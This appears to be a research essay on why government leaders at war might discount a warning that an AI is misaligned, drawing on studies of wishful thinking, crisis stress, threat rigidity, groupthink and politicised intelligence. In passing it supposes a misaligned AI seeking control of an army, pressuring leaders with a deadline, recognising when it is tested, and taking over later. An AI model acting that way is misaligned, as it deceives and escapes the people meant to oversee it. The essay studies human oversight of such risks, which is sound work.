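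Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some leaned towards pessimism. Those who were biased in one half of the rounds tended to be biased in the other half too. A government's interpretation of a warning might therefore depend on who reads it.

### People who could not avoid the risk

Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, looked for the same bias outside the laboratory. In May 2020 they surveyed American employees who were on furlough or working from home and had no choice about going back. Employees due back soon were more optimistic about the added risk of COVID-19 infection at work than those due back later. Those due back soon were also less optimistic about the risk at home, so they saw a smaller difference in risk between the two places.

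People who were about to return may have heard more about their employer's precautions. This could explain their optimism about work, but not easily their pessimism about home. Nor does it readily explain why the differences were larger among people more likely to become severely ill, as Cohn says in an abstract of the study. That pattern suggests that higher stakes increase the bias, contrary to the result with 10 pence and £5. However, the survey's result is harder to interpret because it compared different people, while the experiment varied the stakes for the same people.

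Neither group could do anything about the danger, whereas a leader can refuse the AI. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether people would be less biased if they could pay to prevent the bad outcome, and a threat removed optimism in other experiments. A leader who is sure that refusing means defeat may feel as trapped as the employees did. But a frightened leader could also find comfort in underestimating the chance of defeat, and would then see less need for the AI and have less reason to dismiss the warning.

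### What a discounted warning does to the decision

Even a moderate discount can reverse a decision. In the wartime example, the acceptance threshold was about 5%. Suppose the leader starts with an estimate of 1%, and the adviser reports a test result that is ten times likelier if the AI is misaligned than if it is loyal. The starting odds of misalignment are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies them by ten:

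(1 / 99) × 10 = 10 / 99

Odds of 10 to 99 are a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%. The leader should refuse the AI.

Now suppose the leader gives the warning only 0.3 of its weight. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so this means multiplying the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by 0.3. The factor of 10 becomes 10^0.3, or about 2, and the odds become 2 to 99. The leader's estimate is then 2.0%, so the leader accepts. In this example, the leader would accept at any weight below about 0.72. Discounting the warning would not change the right decision in the peacetime version, where the threshold was 0.5% and the leader should have refused at the starting estimate of 1%.

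More warnings would eventually correct the error, but slowly. If the warnings were independent and equally strong, a second would raise the biased leader's estimate to 3.9% and a third to 7.4%, while an unbiased leader would be at 50% after two. The weight of 0.3 is invented, and nobody has measured how much of a misalignment warning a leader would ignore. Engelmann and colleagues caution that their effect sizes are unlikely to predict the size of the bias in particular applications.

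An observer could easily mistake an honest disagreement for this bias. A leader who started at 0.1% and gave the warning its full weight would end at about 1% and would also accept the AI. To tell the two leaders apart, the observer would need their estimates from both before and after the warning.

The experiments suggest that bias about an AI warning will be strongest when the leader sees the system as an escape from a loss and the evidence is ambiguous, as test results usually are. A leader who knows how much depends on the answer may order more tests and study them carefully. This would help if the tests gave a clearer answer, as counting the dots did. But they may not if the model can recognise that it is being tested, and the leader could then work much harder at the question and be no less biased. Mental habits would add to the problem with or without an enemy, because a year of good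 service is more vivid to the leader who received it than a misalignment rate in a technical report.

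## Acute stress and too little time

Leaders who have no wish to disbelieve a warning can still mishandle it because they are frightened, tired and short of time. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, defines psychological stress as the anxiety or fear people feel when they perceive a severe threat to something they value. By this definition, stress is a reaction to events such as an enemy offensive, and two leaders facing the same offensive may feel very different amounts of stress. International crises tend to be very stressful because they threaten both the country and the leader's reputation, often begin with a shock, seem to demand a quick response, and exhaust people if they last.

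Lack of time is a separate problem from stress, though the two often occur together. Even a calm leader with three hours to decide has to leave some evidence unread, and doing so isn't an error.

### How a warning gets lost

In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, a paper on responses to disasters and environmental hazards, Lindell and Perry (2012) write that people have to receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it before they can act on it. Suppose an army expects an attack in two days and an AI could help to stop it. An adviser sends the head of government a ten-page report on the AI's behaviour in tests.

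The report is one of many messages she has to deal with. George says that acute stress impairs attention, so she may read the cover note and turn back to the map. If she does read the report, she may take in less of it than usual. Acute stress also makes people less receptive to information that challenges their beliefs and less tolerant of ambiguity. The adviser is offering a probability and reasons, when she would like a yes or a no.

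She is also likely to consider fewer options, and to prefer ones that have worked before. Her cabinet might argue about whether to accept or refuse the AI and never discuss using it for air defence alone. Finally, she may decide too early. George describes policymakers who rush to a decision to end the discomfort of being undecided, losing time they could have used to get more advice. She might decide on the first evening, although the adviser could have run another test overnight.

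Some of the evidence for these effects comes from Ole Holsti's study of the crisis that led to the First World War. As stress rose, European leaders often disregarded or rejected information that did not fit their expectations and preferences, and they concentrated on immediate consequences. They also came to believe that they had few options left while their adversaries had many, which made them feel less responsible for what they did. A leader who thinks like this could accept a suspect AI and feel that the enemy had made the decision. But 1914 is a single crisis that ended in catastrophe, so it doesn't show how often leaders under similar stress do better.

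Moderate stress can improve performance, because a threat makes people more alert. Psychologists describe the relationship as an inverted U, in which performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls. George warns that the turning point differs between people, between tasks, and even for the same person on different occasions. This makes it hard to predict decisions from the curve, although people can easily fit it to a decision after they know the outcome.

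### Hope and time in the conflict model

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann tried to explain when stress helps and when it harms. Their 1977 conflict model concerns the inner conflict between wanting to accept a course of action and wanting to reject it. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) describes and tests the model. A person's response in the model depends on their answers to four questions, taken in order. The table applies these questions to a leader who is fighting without an AI's help and could accept it.

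| Question | Response if the answer is no | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if I don't change course? | Unconflicted adherence | Fights on without the AI |
| Are the risks serious if I do change? | Unconflicted change | Accepts the AI without looking into it |
| Can I realistically hope for a better solution? | Defensive avoidance | Delays, leaves the decision to someone else, or plays down the warning |
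| Is there enough time to find it? | Hypervigilance, a state close to panic | Seizes the first option that promises escape |

If all four answers are yes, the response is vigilance. The leader looks for other options, seeks new information even if it is unwelcome, and weighs the consequences before choosing.

A misalignment warning changes a leader's answer to the question about the risks of changing course. A leader who is losing could otherwise accept the AI without feeling conflict, but the warning makes accepting it look dangerous too. How well she handles the warning then depends on whether she has hope of a better option and enough time. Janis, in *Problems of International Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, calls lack of hope one of the major causes of defensive avoidance. A leader without hope may engage in what the model calls *bolstering*, exaggerating the good consequences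 of her preferred option and minimising the bad ones. George adds that sycophantic or equally stressed subordinates can make this worse.

Bolstering is a motivated bias, and Egypt's 1969 plan for a war of attrition looks like an example. Hypervigilance is different because it can impair the judgment of someone who has no preference. A panicking leader might accept the AI because it promises rescue, but might just as easily ban it an hour after reading the warning.

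The evidence for the model is thin. Janis and Mann based it on research into how people react to emergencies such as floods, air raids and serious illness, and acknowledged that nobody had designed a study to test it decisively. Tait surveyed executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded plants, or planned to. If the model is right, the executives should have been most vigilant under moderate stress. Only one of four measures of vigilance, the number of alternatives they considered, showed this pattern, and the result was weak (p < 0.08, which misses the usual standard of 0.05). Two other measures rose with stress, and the fourth was unrelated to it. Choosing a factory site may never be frightening enough to cause panic, so the survey is weak evidence of how people react to the extreme stress of a war.

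Michael Brecher's work on Israel is closer to the case of a leader at war. Two coders analysed descriptions of the 1967 and 1973 crises, and Brecher concluded that Israeli decision-makers considered alternatives more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level, and less carefully once it became intense. Janis and Mann would expect this, though the finding comes from only two crises in one country.

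### Threat and rigidity

A government can also become worse at listening without anyone panicking. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) propose that individuals, groups and organisations respond similarly to a threat to their vital interests. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes make them more likely to rely on the response they know best. A defence ministry might, for example, cancel the weekly meeting at which its software testers report and leave decisions about the AI to one general and his staff.

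How a threat affects a group depends on where the group thinks the threat comes from and whether it expects to win. Members who face an outside enemy they think they can beat draw together, support the leader and play down dissent. If they blame their own side's failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls and dissent appears. Nobody has tested how an AI's offer of decisive help would affect this, but it might leave an adviser who warns about the AI without allies. The adviser might find some in a cabinet that expects defeat, because its members should be quarrelling. Once the AI makes victory look possible, they have a reason to close ranks.

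Staw and colleagues think that rigidity, or falling back on a proven response, may be right when conditions change gradually and dangerous when they change radically. Rigidity also doesn't always lead an army to keep using the AI. An army that has never used the system would fall back on fighting without it, which in practice means heeding the warning. An army that has planned its supplies with the system for a year would probably keep using it, and rigidity would then add to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence.

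Staw and colleagues based their argument on existing research, much of it on individuals in the 1940s and 1950s, and did not collect new data. Some later evidence supports it. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, used a quasi-natural experiment, which relies on a real event instead of a laboratory treatment, and found that the threat of losing knowledge can make companies' research and development more rigid. But DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, complain that researchers have often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions, and say the field still needs to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

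### Experiments on haste

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan published an experiment in which 101 students solved decision problems on a computer. Some worked under stress they could control, some under stress they could not control, and some under no stress. The stressed students were more likely to answer before considering all the options, and they looked through the options less systematically. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. How students scanned the options also correlated with whether they answered correctly.

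The students in Keinan's experiment had no time limit, so those under stress hurried unnecessarily. This supports George's description of leaders who decide before they have to. A frightened leader who is given another day may therefore still not read the warning properly.

Tait describes an experiment by Jay Christensen-Szalanski in which business students had either five or 45 minutes to analyse case studies. Those with five minutes were less confident in their solutions and much more likely to say they would have preferred a different, more complex method. They apparently knew they had cut corners, and a leader who knows they have done the same might at least keep the decision open to revision.

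Time pressure could even make a leader take the warning more seriously. Peter Wright found that people under time pressure gave more weight to negative information about their options. A leader who did the same might focus mainly on the AI's failed test, but she might also focus mainly on the risk of defeat if she refused to use it. Experiments by Neil Garrett and colleagues, in which people under threat took in bad news more readily, also suggest that stress doesn't always make people ignore warnings.

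### What stress does to thinking

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Grant Shields and colleagues conducted one on executive functions, the mental processes people use to control their thoughts and actions. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017) summarises their results. Stress impaired working memory, which holds information in mind for use, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to adjust when the rules change. It also made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back automatic responses.

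Dang argues that Shields and colleagues put some of the tasks in the wrong categories, which casts doubt on the last two results. Shields (2017) replies in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research. The results on flexibility also vary. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* reports the impairment in men but not women, while *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement.

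One experiment on flexibility resembles the problem of an AI that has served well but may now be dangerous. According to Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers*, researchers showed people previously safe images, now paired with electric shocks. Stressed participants reacted less strongly to the new danger than the others did, as though they still partly thought of the images as safe. However, they were learning from shocks, while a leader would be reading a written warning about the AI.

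### Risk, and the future

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 experiments on stress and decisions, with 1,829 participants. They found that stress made people take more risks overall, according to *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022). The effect was small (0.26 standard deviations) in tasks where taking risks led to worse results, and almost zero (0.01) in other tasks.

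Studies disagree about whether stress affects risk-taking differently in men and women. Several found that stress makes men take more risks and women fewer. Others found that stressed men became more cautious, or that the sexes did not differ. In Starcke and Brand's analysis, sex did not significantly change the effect of stress. In the experiments that used social stress, however, the difference just missed significance (p = 0.051), with men taking more risks and women fewer. In a later simulation of waste-water treatment by Starcke and others, stress increased risk-taking in women but not in men.

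Dreyer and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the strength of the bodily response may matter more than sex. They tested 80 students, half of whom had to give a speech about their own death in front of judges, do mental arithmetic and put an arm in icy water. In a gambling task, students whose levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose a lot chose more safely than those whose levels rose little and those who had faced no stress. These studies give no good basis for using a leader's sex to predict how they will behave. It is also unclear which decision a taste for risk would favour, since a leader at war can lose everything by accepting the AI or by refusing it.

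Stress might also make leaders care too much about this week's battle and too little about a possible AI takeover years later. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) reviews 11 studies of this kind of impatience, in which 1,097 participants chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Stressed participants leaned towards the earlier sum by 0.18 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 towards the earlier sum to 0.20 towards the later one. Without one outlying study, the effect shrank to 0.03.

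An earlier meta-analysis found a moderate to large effect, but it included studies that measured stress by questionnaire. People with stressful lives often differ in income and education too, which could explain their impatience. Forbes and colleagues included only experiments that caused stress and compared it with a calmer condition, so their result is better evidence about a sudden crisis. However, participants in these experiments made choices about money, and none of them feared losing their country.

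*Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. In its experiment with 57 male students, the stressed group less often chose the option that paid better in the long run. But these students had to learn the payoffs by trial and error, while the participants in Forbes and colleagues' studies knew the sums and dates. Stress may therefore have impaired the students' learning without changing how much they cared about the future. That explanation is uncertain, because Forbes and colleagues mention another learning task in which stressed people did more to maximise their long-term rewards.

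### From students to a war cabinet

Laboratory experiments on students are a poor guide to how a war cabinet behaves under stress. Holsti and George pointed out in 1975 that political leaders are older and more experienced, face more complicated problems, and have advisers and organisations around them, while many experiments isolate the participant. People who reach high office have usually learned to make hard decisions under pressure. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a "challenge" state, in which people believe they can cope with a demanding situation, from a "threat" state, in which they feel it exceeds their resources. A practised leader may be in a challenge state in a situation that would put a student in a threat state.

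Some leaders have nevertheless broken down. Stalin seems to have been briefly depressed after the German invasion of 1941, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse after the failure at Suez in 1956. An official told George that two important members of President Kennedy's advisory group became passive during the Cuban missile crisis and could not do their jobs. Their colleagues noticed and took over, and scholars generally think the group performed well. Colleagues would find it harder to correct narrowed attention that nobody can see, especially if their own attention has narrowed too.

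Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock studied leaders more directly by scoring archived government messages for *integrative complexity*, or how far a text recognises several sides of a question and connects them. They reported in 1977 that leaders' messages were less complex in crises that ended in war than in crises that ended peacefully. Complexity fell as the crisis of 1914 neared its climax, but rose in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

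The decline in complexity in 1914 fits the idea that extreme stress simplifies thinking. But the decision to go to war may have caused the decline instead, because a government that has already made that decision has little reason to write subtle messages. The rise in 1962 shows that complexity need not fall even when leaders fear a nuclear war. George also cites detailed case studies of other crises in which leaders' decision-making often improved or stayed acceptable, though nobody could measure directly how much stress those leaders felt.

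Time to recover probably helps leaders cope with acute stress. President Truman's first reaction to China's intervention in Korea was to blame his Republican opponents, but he then settled down to deal with the crisis. George thinks such defensive reactions can give people a chance to regain their balance, which they may not get if they have to respond at once.

The evidence on training is mostly indirect. George recommends that leaders rehearse crises. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests that crew resource management, a method of training flight crews to communicate and share decisions, can reduce rigidity, as can the practices of organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. It bases this on a synthesis of theory and research, not a trial with cabinets. Preparation can also backfire because, as George notes, organisations in a crisis may apply existing plans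 without adapting them. If officers have planned to activate the AI when the front breaks, they may do so even though the warning arrived after they made the plan.

### Who sets the deadline

A leader with an enemy column two days from the capital faces a deadline she cannot negotiate. A supplier or the AI might also announce that an offer of help expires at midnight. Both deadlines can frighten her into deciding quickly, but she should respond to them differently.

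In the wartime example, where the acceptance threshold was about 5%, suppose the leader puts the probability of misalignment at 3%. Accepting now has an expected loss of 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 0.1, or about 0.40, against 0.60 for refusing. Her adviser offers to run one more test, which gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the AI is misaligned and 8% of the time if it is loyal. If she waits, then refuses after an alarming result and accepts after a clean one, the expected loss falls by about 0.19, to 0.21. Defeat counts as a loss of 1, so she should wait unless her generals estimate that the delay would raise the chance of defeat by more than about 19 percentage points.

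If the party offering the AI set the deadline, she needs to know whether the offer will really lapse. Let b be the probability that it will still stand after the test. Waiting is better when:

0.21b + 0.60(1 − b) < 0.40

That is true when b is above about 52%. A supplier who wants the contract will probably still want it on Thursday, and a misaligned AI seeking control of an army has little reason to withdraw its offer.

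The deadline may also be evidence about the AI. If misaligned systems were three times as likely as loyal ones to demand an answer by midnight, the demand alone would raise the leader's estimate from 3% to 8.5%, and she should refuse. The factor of three is invented, and a loyal AI might also press for a quick answer because it can see that the front is about to collapse, but her own officers could check a deadline set by events. None of the experiments above compared such deadlines with ones imposed by the party demanding an answer. A leader who is frightened and impatient with ambiguity could easily treat the supplier's midnight deadline as if the enemy had set it.

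## Small groups of advisers and groupthink

Heads of government usually discuss a warning with a few ministers, officials and officers, and the group may reject it even though some members privately believe it. Irving Janis, the psychologist behind the conflict model of stress, used the word *groupthink* for cases where a group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. *Groupthink*, an early draft of his argument, starts from the question President Kennedy asked after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis ruled out stupidity because he considered Kennedy's advisers among the most talented people ever to serve an American government.

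### From a close group to a bad decision

Janis's causal theory of groupthink starts with a *cohesive* group, whose members value belonging to it and want to keep one another's approval. Such a group is more likely to fall into groupthink if it is cut off from outside experts, if its leader pushes a preferred option, if it has no methodical way of comparing options, and if its members think alike. The danger increases when the group faces a stressful external threat and sees little hope of a better solution than the leader's. Members then turn to each other for reassurance, which disagreement would undermine.

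The drive for agreement produces eight symptoms. The group believes that it cannot fail and that its cause is moral. It explains away bad news and thinks of its enemies in stereotypes. Members with doubts keep quiet, and the others take their silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects to stop. Some members become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the leader and the group.

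According to *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, a group affected by groupthink considers too few alternatives, searches poorly for information, processes it selectively and fails to examine the risks of its preferred solution. A cabinet affected by groupthink could discuss an AI's offer of help at length without consulting anyone who had tested the system.

Janis added stress from external threats to his list of conditions for groupthink fairly late. Esser's (1998) review of groupthink research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, traces the addition to Janis's study of Watergate, in which the Nixon White House covered up its involvement in a burglary. The threat to that group came from investigators and reporters, so the case provides little evidence of how a foreign enemy affects a cabinet.

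### The Bay of Pigs

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a plan by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to overthrow Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. According to a lecture from HSTalks, Eisenhower hoped to deal with both a new communist country 90 miles from Florida and a large number of Cuban exiles demanding action. Kennedy inherited the plan when he took office in January 1961. It called for about 1,400 exiles, whom the CIA was training in Guatemala, to land on the Cuban coast, hold a beachhead and set off an uprising.

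The CIA first proposed a landing near the town of Trinidad, where the exiles could escape into the Escambray Mountains if the invasion failed. Kennedy wanted a quieter landing that the United States could plausibly deny, so the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs. The mountains were now about 80 miles away across swamps, but the advisers kept talking as if the exiles could still reach them.

Kennedy let the CIA officials who had designed the plan dominate the meetings and answer each criticism themselves. When Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, asked whether his experts could examine the plan, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because it was secret. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, wrote memos against the invasion but said little at the meetings. The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger to stop pushing because the president had made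 up his mind. Janis saw this as mindguarding. In early April Senator William Fulbright came to a meeting and condemned the plan. Kennedy then asked the others for their opinions one by one instead of discussing Fulbright's objections, and most supported the plan.

The exiles landed on 17 April. Their bombers had failed to destroy Castro's air force two days earlier, and Kennedy had cancelled a second strike to hide the American role. Cuban planes sank supply ships, no uprising came, and within three days the invasion was over. More than 100 exiles died and about 1,200 became prisoners.

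In 1998 the Stanford scholar Roderick Kramer re-examined Janis's accounts of the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vietnam War, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had been unavailable to Janis. He found that much of this evidence did not support Janis, who had overstated the influence of group dynamics and understated that of politics. Kennedy had attacked his opponents during the election campaign for being weak on Cuba. He would have looked weak himself if he had then cancelled a plan begun by Eisenhower, a celebrated general, and a brigade of angry exiles would have come home and publicized the cancellation. A president with these worries might have approved a poor plan even if Schlesinger had objected forcefully.

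*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) also looks for an explanation within the group, but suggests that the Bay of Pigs and Watergate groups both had a "runaway norm", in which members try to outdo each other in whatever the group admires. A member of such a group may go beyond what his colleagues want, whereas Janis's typical member hides his doubts to conform.

The Cuban missile crisis counts against the idea that threat produces groupthink. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, a far greater danger than Castro had been in 1961. Many of the same advisers took part, yet Janis used their handling of the crisis as a model of good deliberation. Kennedy had changed the procedure by then, staying away from some meetings so that people would speak freely and letting outside experts question the options. In *Decision-Making during Crisis*,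 Beckner also finds that Kennedy's decisions on Cuba and Vietnam tended to come from a poorer process when there was more groupthink. However, the symptoms of groupthink overlap with those of a poor process, which weakens this result.

### Tests on historical crises

Janis chose the failures he studied knowing how they had ended, so other people needed to test his theory. Esser considers a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and four colleagues the most rigorous one on historical cases. They took Janis's seven cases and added three that he had suggested might involve groupthink: Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, and the American missions to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980. They used historians' accounts to rank a fixed set of statements by how well each described a group, a technique called a Q-sort. They then compared each group's profile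 with ideal profiles of vigilance, groupthink and other ways of deciding badly.

The comparison confirmed Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Chamberlain's cabinet also fitted the groupthink profile. The two rescue missions did not, even though the Iran mission was a disaster that killed eight American servicemen, so a fiasco is not in itself evidence of groupthink.

Tetlock and his colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of Janis's model predicted the next. Faults in a group's structure and procedures, such as a leader who pushes one option, strongly predicted the drive for agreement, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which in turn predicted defective decisions. Cohesion and a "provocative situational context", the part of the model that includes external threat, were only weakly linked to the drive for agreement. These estimates are fragile because they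 rest on only ten cases, and they draw on the work of historians who knew how each case ended.

Clark McCauley reached a similar result in 1989 by counting which conditions were present in eight decisions. He treated the missile crisis as two decisions because he thought Kennedy's group first rushed into wanting a tough military response, then carefully chose a blockade. The number of conditions predicted groupthink poorly. Pearl Harbor met three of McCauley's eight conditions and still counted as groupthink, while the choice of a blockade met five and did not. The best predictors were insulation, a leader promoting one option and like-minded members. Time pressure and other features of the situation did not predict groupthink, and neither did cohesion, since all eight groups were cohesive.

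Studies of larger samples have mostly supported Janis's account of groupthink. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored American presidents' decisions in 19 crises for seven symptoms of defective decision-making. Decisions with more symptoms tended to turn out worse for American interests and to increase international conflict more. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, examined the same crises for conditions that preceded the errors. Five predicted them: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure towards uniformity. A recent failure, which Janis had expected to make a group more vulnerable, did not predict errors.

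The most direct evidence on threat comes from *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002). They coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. Stress, time limits and other features of the situation made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the group processed information. The group's structure and how it handled information were both significantly related to the outcomes. Their 2010 book extends the research to 39 cases from nine administrations and adds leaders' personalities. In his review of the book, *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, Fulton (2010) praises its exhaustive statistics but calls the book's title misleading.

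One of Janis's symptoms of groupthink concerns the enemy. In 1979 Tetlock analysed public statements by members of the groups Janis had studied. Members in the groupthink cases spoke more simplistically about the issues and more favourably about their own side than those in the other cases, but they were no more negative about their opponents. Hatred of an enemy therefore doesn't seem to have spoiled their judgment, although public statements may hide what people think in private.

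None of this shows that having an enemy is harmless. Nearly every case in these samples was a crisis or a conflict, so the researchers mostly compared more stressful confrontations with less stressful ones. If any serious enemy is enough to distort a group's judgment, and further danger adds little, their tests would miss the effect. They could also miss a threat that works by changing the group's structure. Suppose war leads a prime minister to stop consulting outsiders, and this causes bad decisions. In a statistical model that includes both factors, the damage may appear to come from the lack of consultation rather than the war. Schafer and Crichlow's 1996 result makes this somewhat less likely, because a *tradition* of partial leadership presumably existed before the crisis.

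### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can threaten some groups and not others. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink, and only one research team had manipulated threat directly. In 1992 Marlene Turner and her colleagues told some groups that they would be videotaped and that the tape would be used as a training film if they performed poorly. The groups then had to decide how to help a work team with an ageing, slow member. Among cohesive groups, those under threat made worse decisions, but among groups without much cohesion, those under threat made better ones.

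In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had a distraction they could blame for a poor result. So Turner's participants seem to have been protecting their group's image, which was less necessary when they had an excuse. A cabinet at war may worry about its image too, but it also has to worry about the enemy's army, and we can learn little about that from a training film.

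The evidence on leadership is stronger. In some studies, each member received facts that the others did not have, so the experimenters could count how many the group discussed. In one experiment, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts, and in another, so did groups whose leaders had a strong need for power. In a study by Carrie Leana, groups whose leaders announced a preferred solution early tended to accept it, though members agreed with it less in private. An official who has seen an AI's worrying test results is in the same position as the participants who were each given different facts, because the warning helps only if she mentions it.

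McCauley classified the Bay of Pigs decision and the escalation in Vietnam as *compliance*, in which members agree publicly but keep their doubts. He classified the other groupthink cases as *internalization*, in which members come to believe in the plan. A leader can discover compliance by asking members in private, but members who believe in the plan will only give more assurances.

The evidence for cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition, was again weak. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Esser suspects that experimenters may not have created the right kind of cohesion, and students probably could not become as close in an hour as ministers who have fought an election together. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in Janis's model and says researchers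 have adequately tested only a few.

### How denial can spread

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents an economic model in which a group deceives itself even though nobody hides information or pressures anyone to agree. All the members see the same bad news, and each can face it or deny it, for example by explaining it away. Denial lets members feel hopeful while they wait for the outcome, but it also leads them to act on a false belief. Whether a member prefers denial can depend on what the others do.

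Suppose two ministers, one for the army and one for the air force, each decide whether to put their forces under an AI's control. Because they share the result of the war, each commitment benefits both ministers by 5 if the AI is loyal and harms both by 5 if it is misaligned. Committing also takes 1 unit of effort from the minister who does it. At first they are 90% confident that the AI is loyal, so both intend to commit. Then a test shows that it is misaligned. A minister who accepts the result does not commit, and one who denies it does. Until the outcome arrives, each feels hope or dread equal to half of what he expects to gain or lose.

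With these invented numbers, Bénabou's equations give the following totals for one minister:

| | His colleague faces the warning | His colleague denies the warning |
|---|---|---|
| He faces it | 0 | −7.5 |
| He denies it | −1 | −7 |

If both face the warning, neither commits and nothing is lost. If only one denies it, he loses 1 in effort and 5 in damage. Even if he fools himself completely and expects to gain 10, that hope is worth only 5 to him. That leaves him at −1, so he would do better to face the warning.

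If his colleague denies the truth, a minister who faces it suffers 5 in damage that he can't prevent and 2.5 in dread, for a total of −7.5. If he joins in the denial, he loses 1 to the effort and the damage rises to 10, but he gains hope. He knows that he tends to suppress bad news, so he is only 90% sure that the AI is loyal. He therefore expects to gain 8, and that hope is worth 4 to him. His total is −7, so denial is now slightly better than facing the truth. Two identical governments could receive the same test result and settle into opposite responses, with both ministers facing it in one and both denying it in the other.

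Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It depends on a colleague's denial doing harm that the minister can't escape. If the AI instead stayed off unless both ministers consented, a minister who faced the warning would get 0 whatever his colleague did, while joining a colleague in denial would still leave him at −7. He might choose denial if he could count on his colleague to refuse consent, since he would enjoy the hope without the damage, but the AI would still stay off. In Bénabou's own model, denial also limits itself when other people's optimism is useful, as when a sports team plays on after a bad start. His teammates' efforts make the bad news less bad, so each player finds it easier to accept.

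An enemy can make the ministers more or less likely to deny the warning. If the war doubled the benefit of a loyal AI to 10 per commitment, a minister would do better to deny the warning even if his colleague faced it. If a misaligned AI did twice as much damage, he would do better to face the warning even if his colleague denied it (−15 against −17.5). Bénabou finds, however, that worse news can drive a realistic group into denial when people's fates are closely tied and their initial confidence is high. The example also leaves out the harm of losing the war without the AI.

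Bénabou predicts that subordinates in a hierarchy will take their attitude from the leader, because the leader's mistakes hurt them far more than theirs hurt the leader. This prediction fits the evidence on leadership, though the mechanism differs from Janis's. Direct evidence for the model is scarce. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of companies outside housing. The managers risked their own money, so they had probably come to believe in the boom. Nobody has measured how much a war cabinet would give up to stay hopeful.

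### What an enemy can change in the room

An enemy more plausibly contributes to groupthink indirectly, by giving leaders reasons to adopt the habits that predict bad decisions. Research gives little support to the claim that it does so by frightening a cabinet into agreement. Rusk cited secrecy when he kept Hilsman's experts away from the Cuban plan, and a government at war has more secrets to protect. Staw and colleagues also expect control to pass to fewer people under threat. A leader can resist both tendencies, as Kennedy did in 1962, but no study has measured how often leaders do.

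A divided cabinet can fail too. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe groups with so many conflicting views that they decide incoherently or not at all. Such a cabinet would probably hear a misalignment warning from someone but might be unable to act on it. If the army was already using the AI, a deadlock would leave it running.

Whether a leader takes a misalignment warning seriously probably depends less on how dangerous the enemy is than on whether she has already said she wants the AI and whether anyone who has tested it is in the room. The risk that she will discount the warning is greatest when the programme is so secret that only its sponsors can attend, as with the CIA's plan to invade Cuba. Once several ministers have made their forces dependent on the system, even talking to them privately may not help, because they may believe what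 they say in its favour.

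## Pressure on the people who write the assessments

Ministers rarely see an AI's test results. They read a summary that someone further down has written and someone else has shortened, and both have their careers to consider. *Politicization* is the shaping of such assessments to fit what policymakers want, either under open pressure or in anticipation of it. It can mislead even an unbiased cabinet, because ministers who reason well can still reach the wrong conclusion from a paper that leaves out the worst results.

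### How an assessment gets bent

The crudest way for a leader to pressure analysts is to order them to change their findings. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, says that clear examples of this are hard to find, partly because a leader who gets caught faces a scandal. A safer method is to appoint a like-minded intelligence chief, who replaces uncooperative subordinates until everyone understands that cooperation earns promotion.

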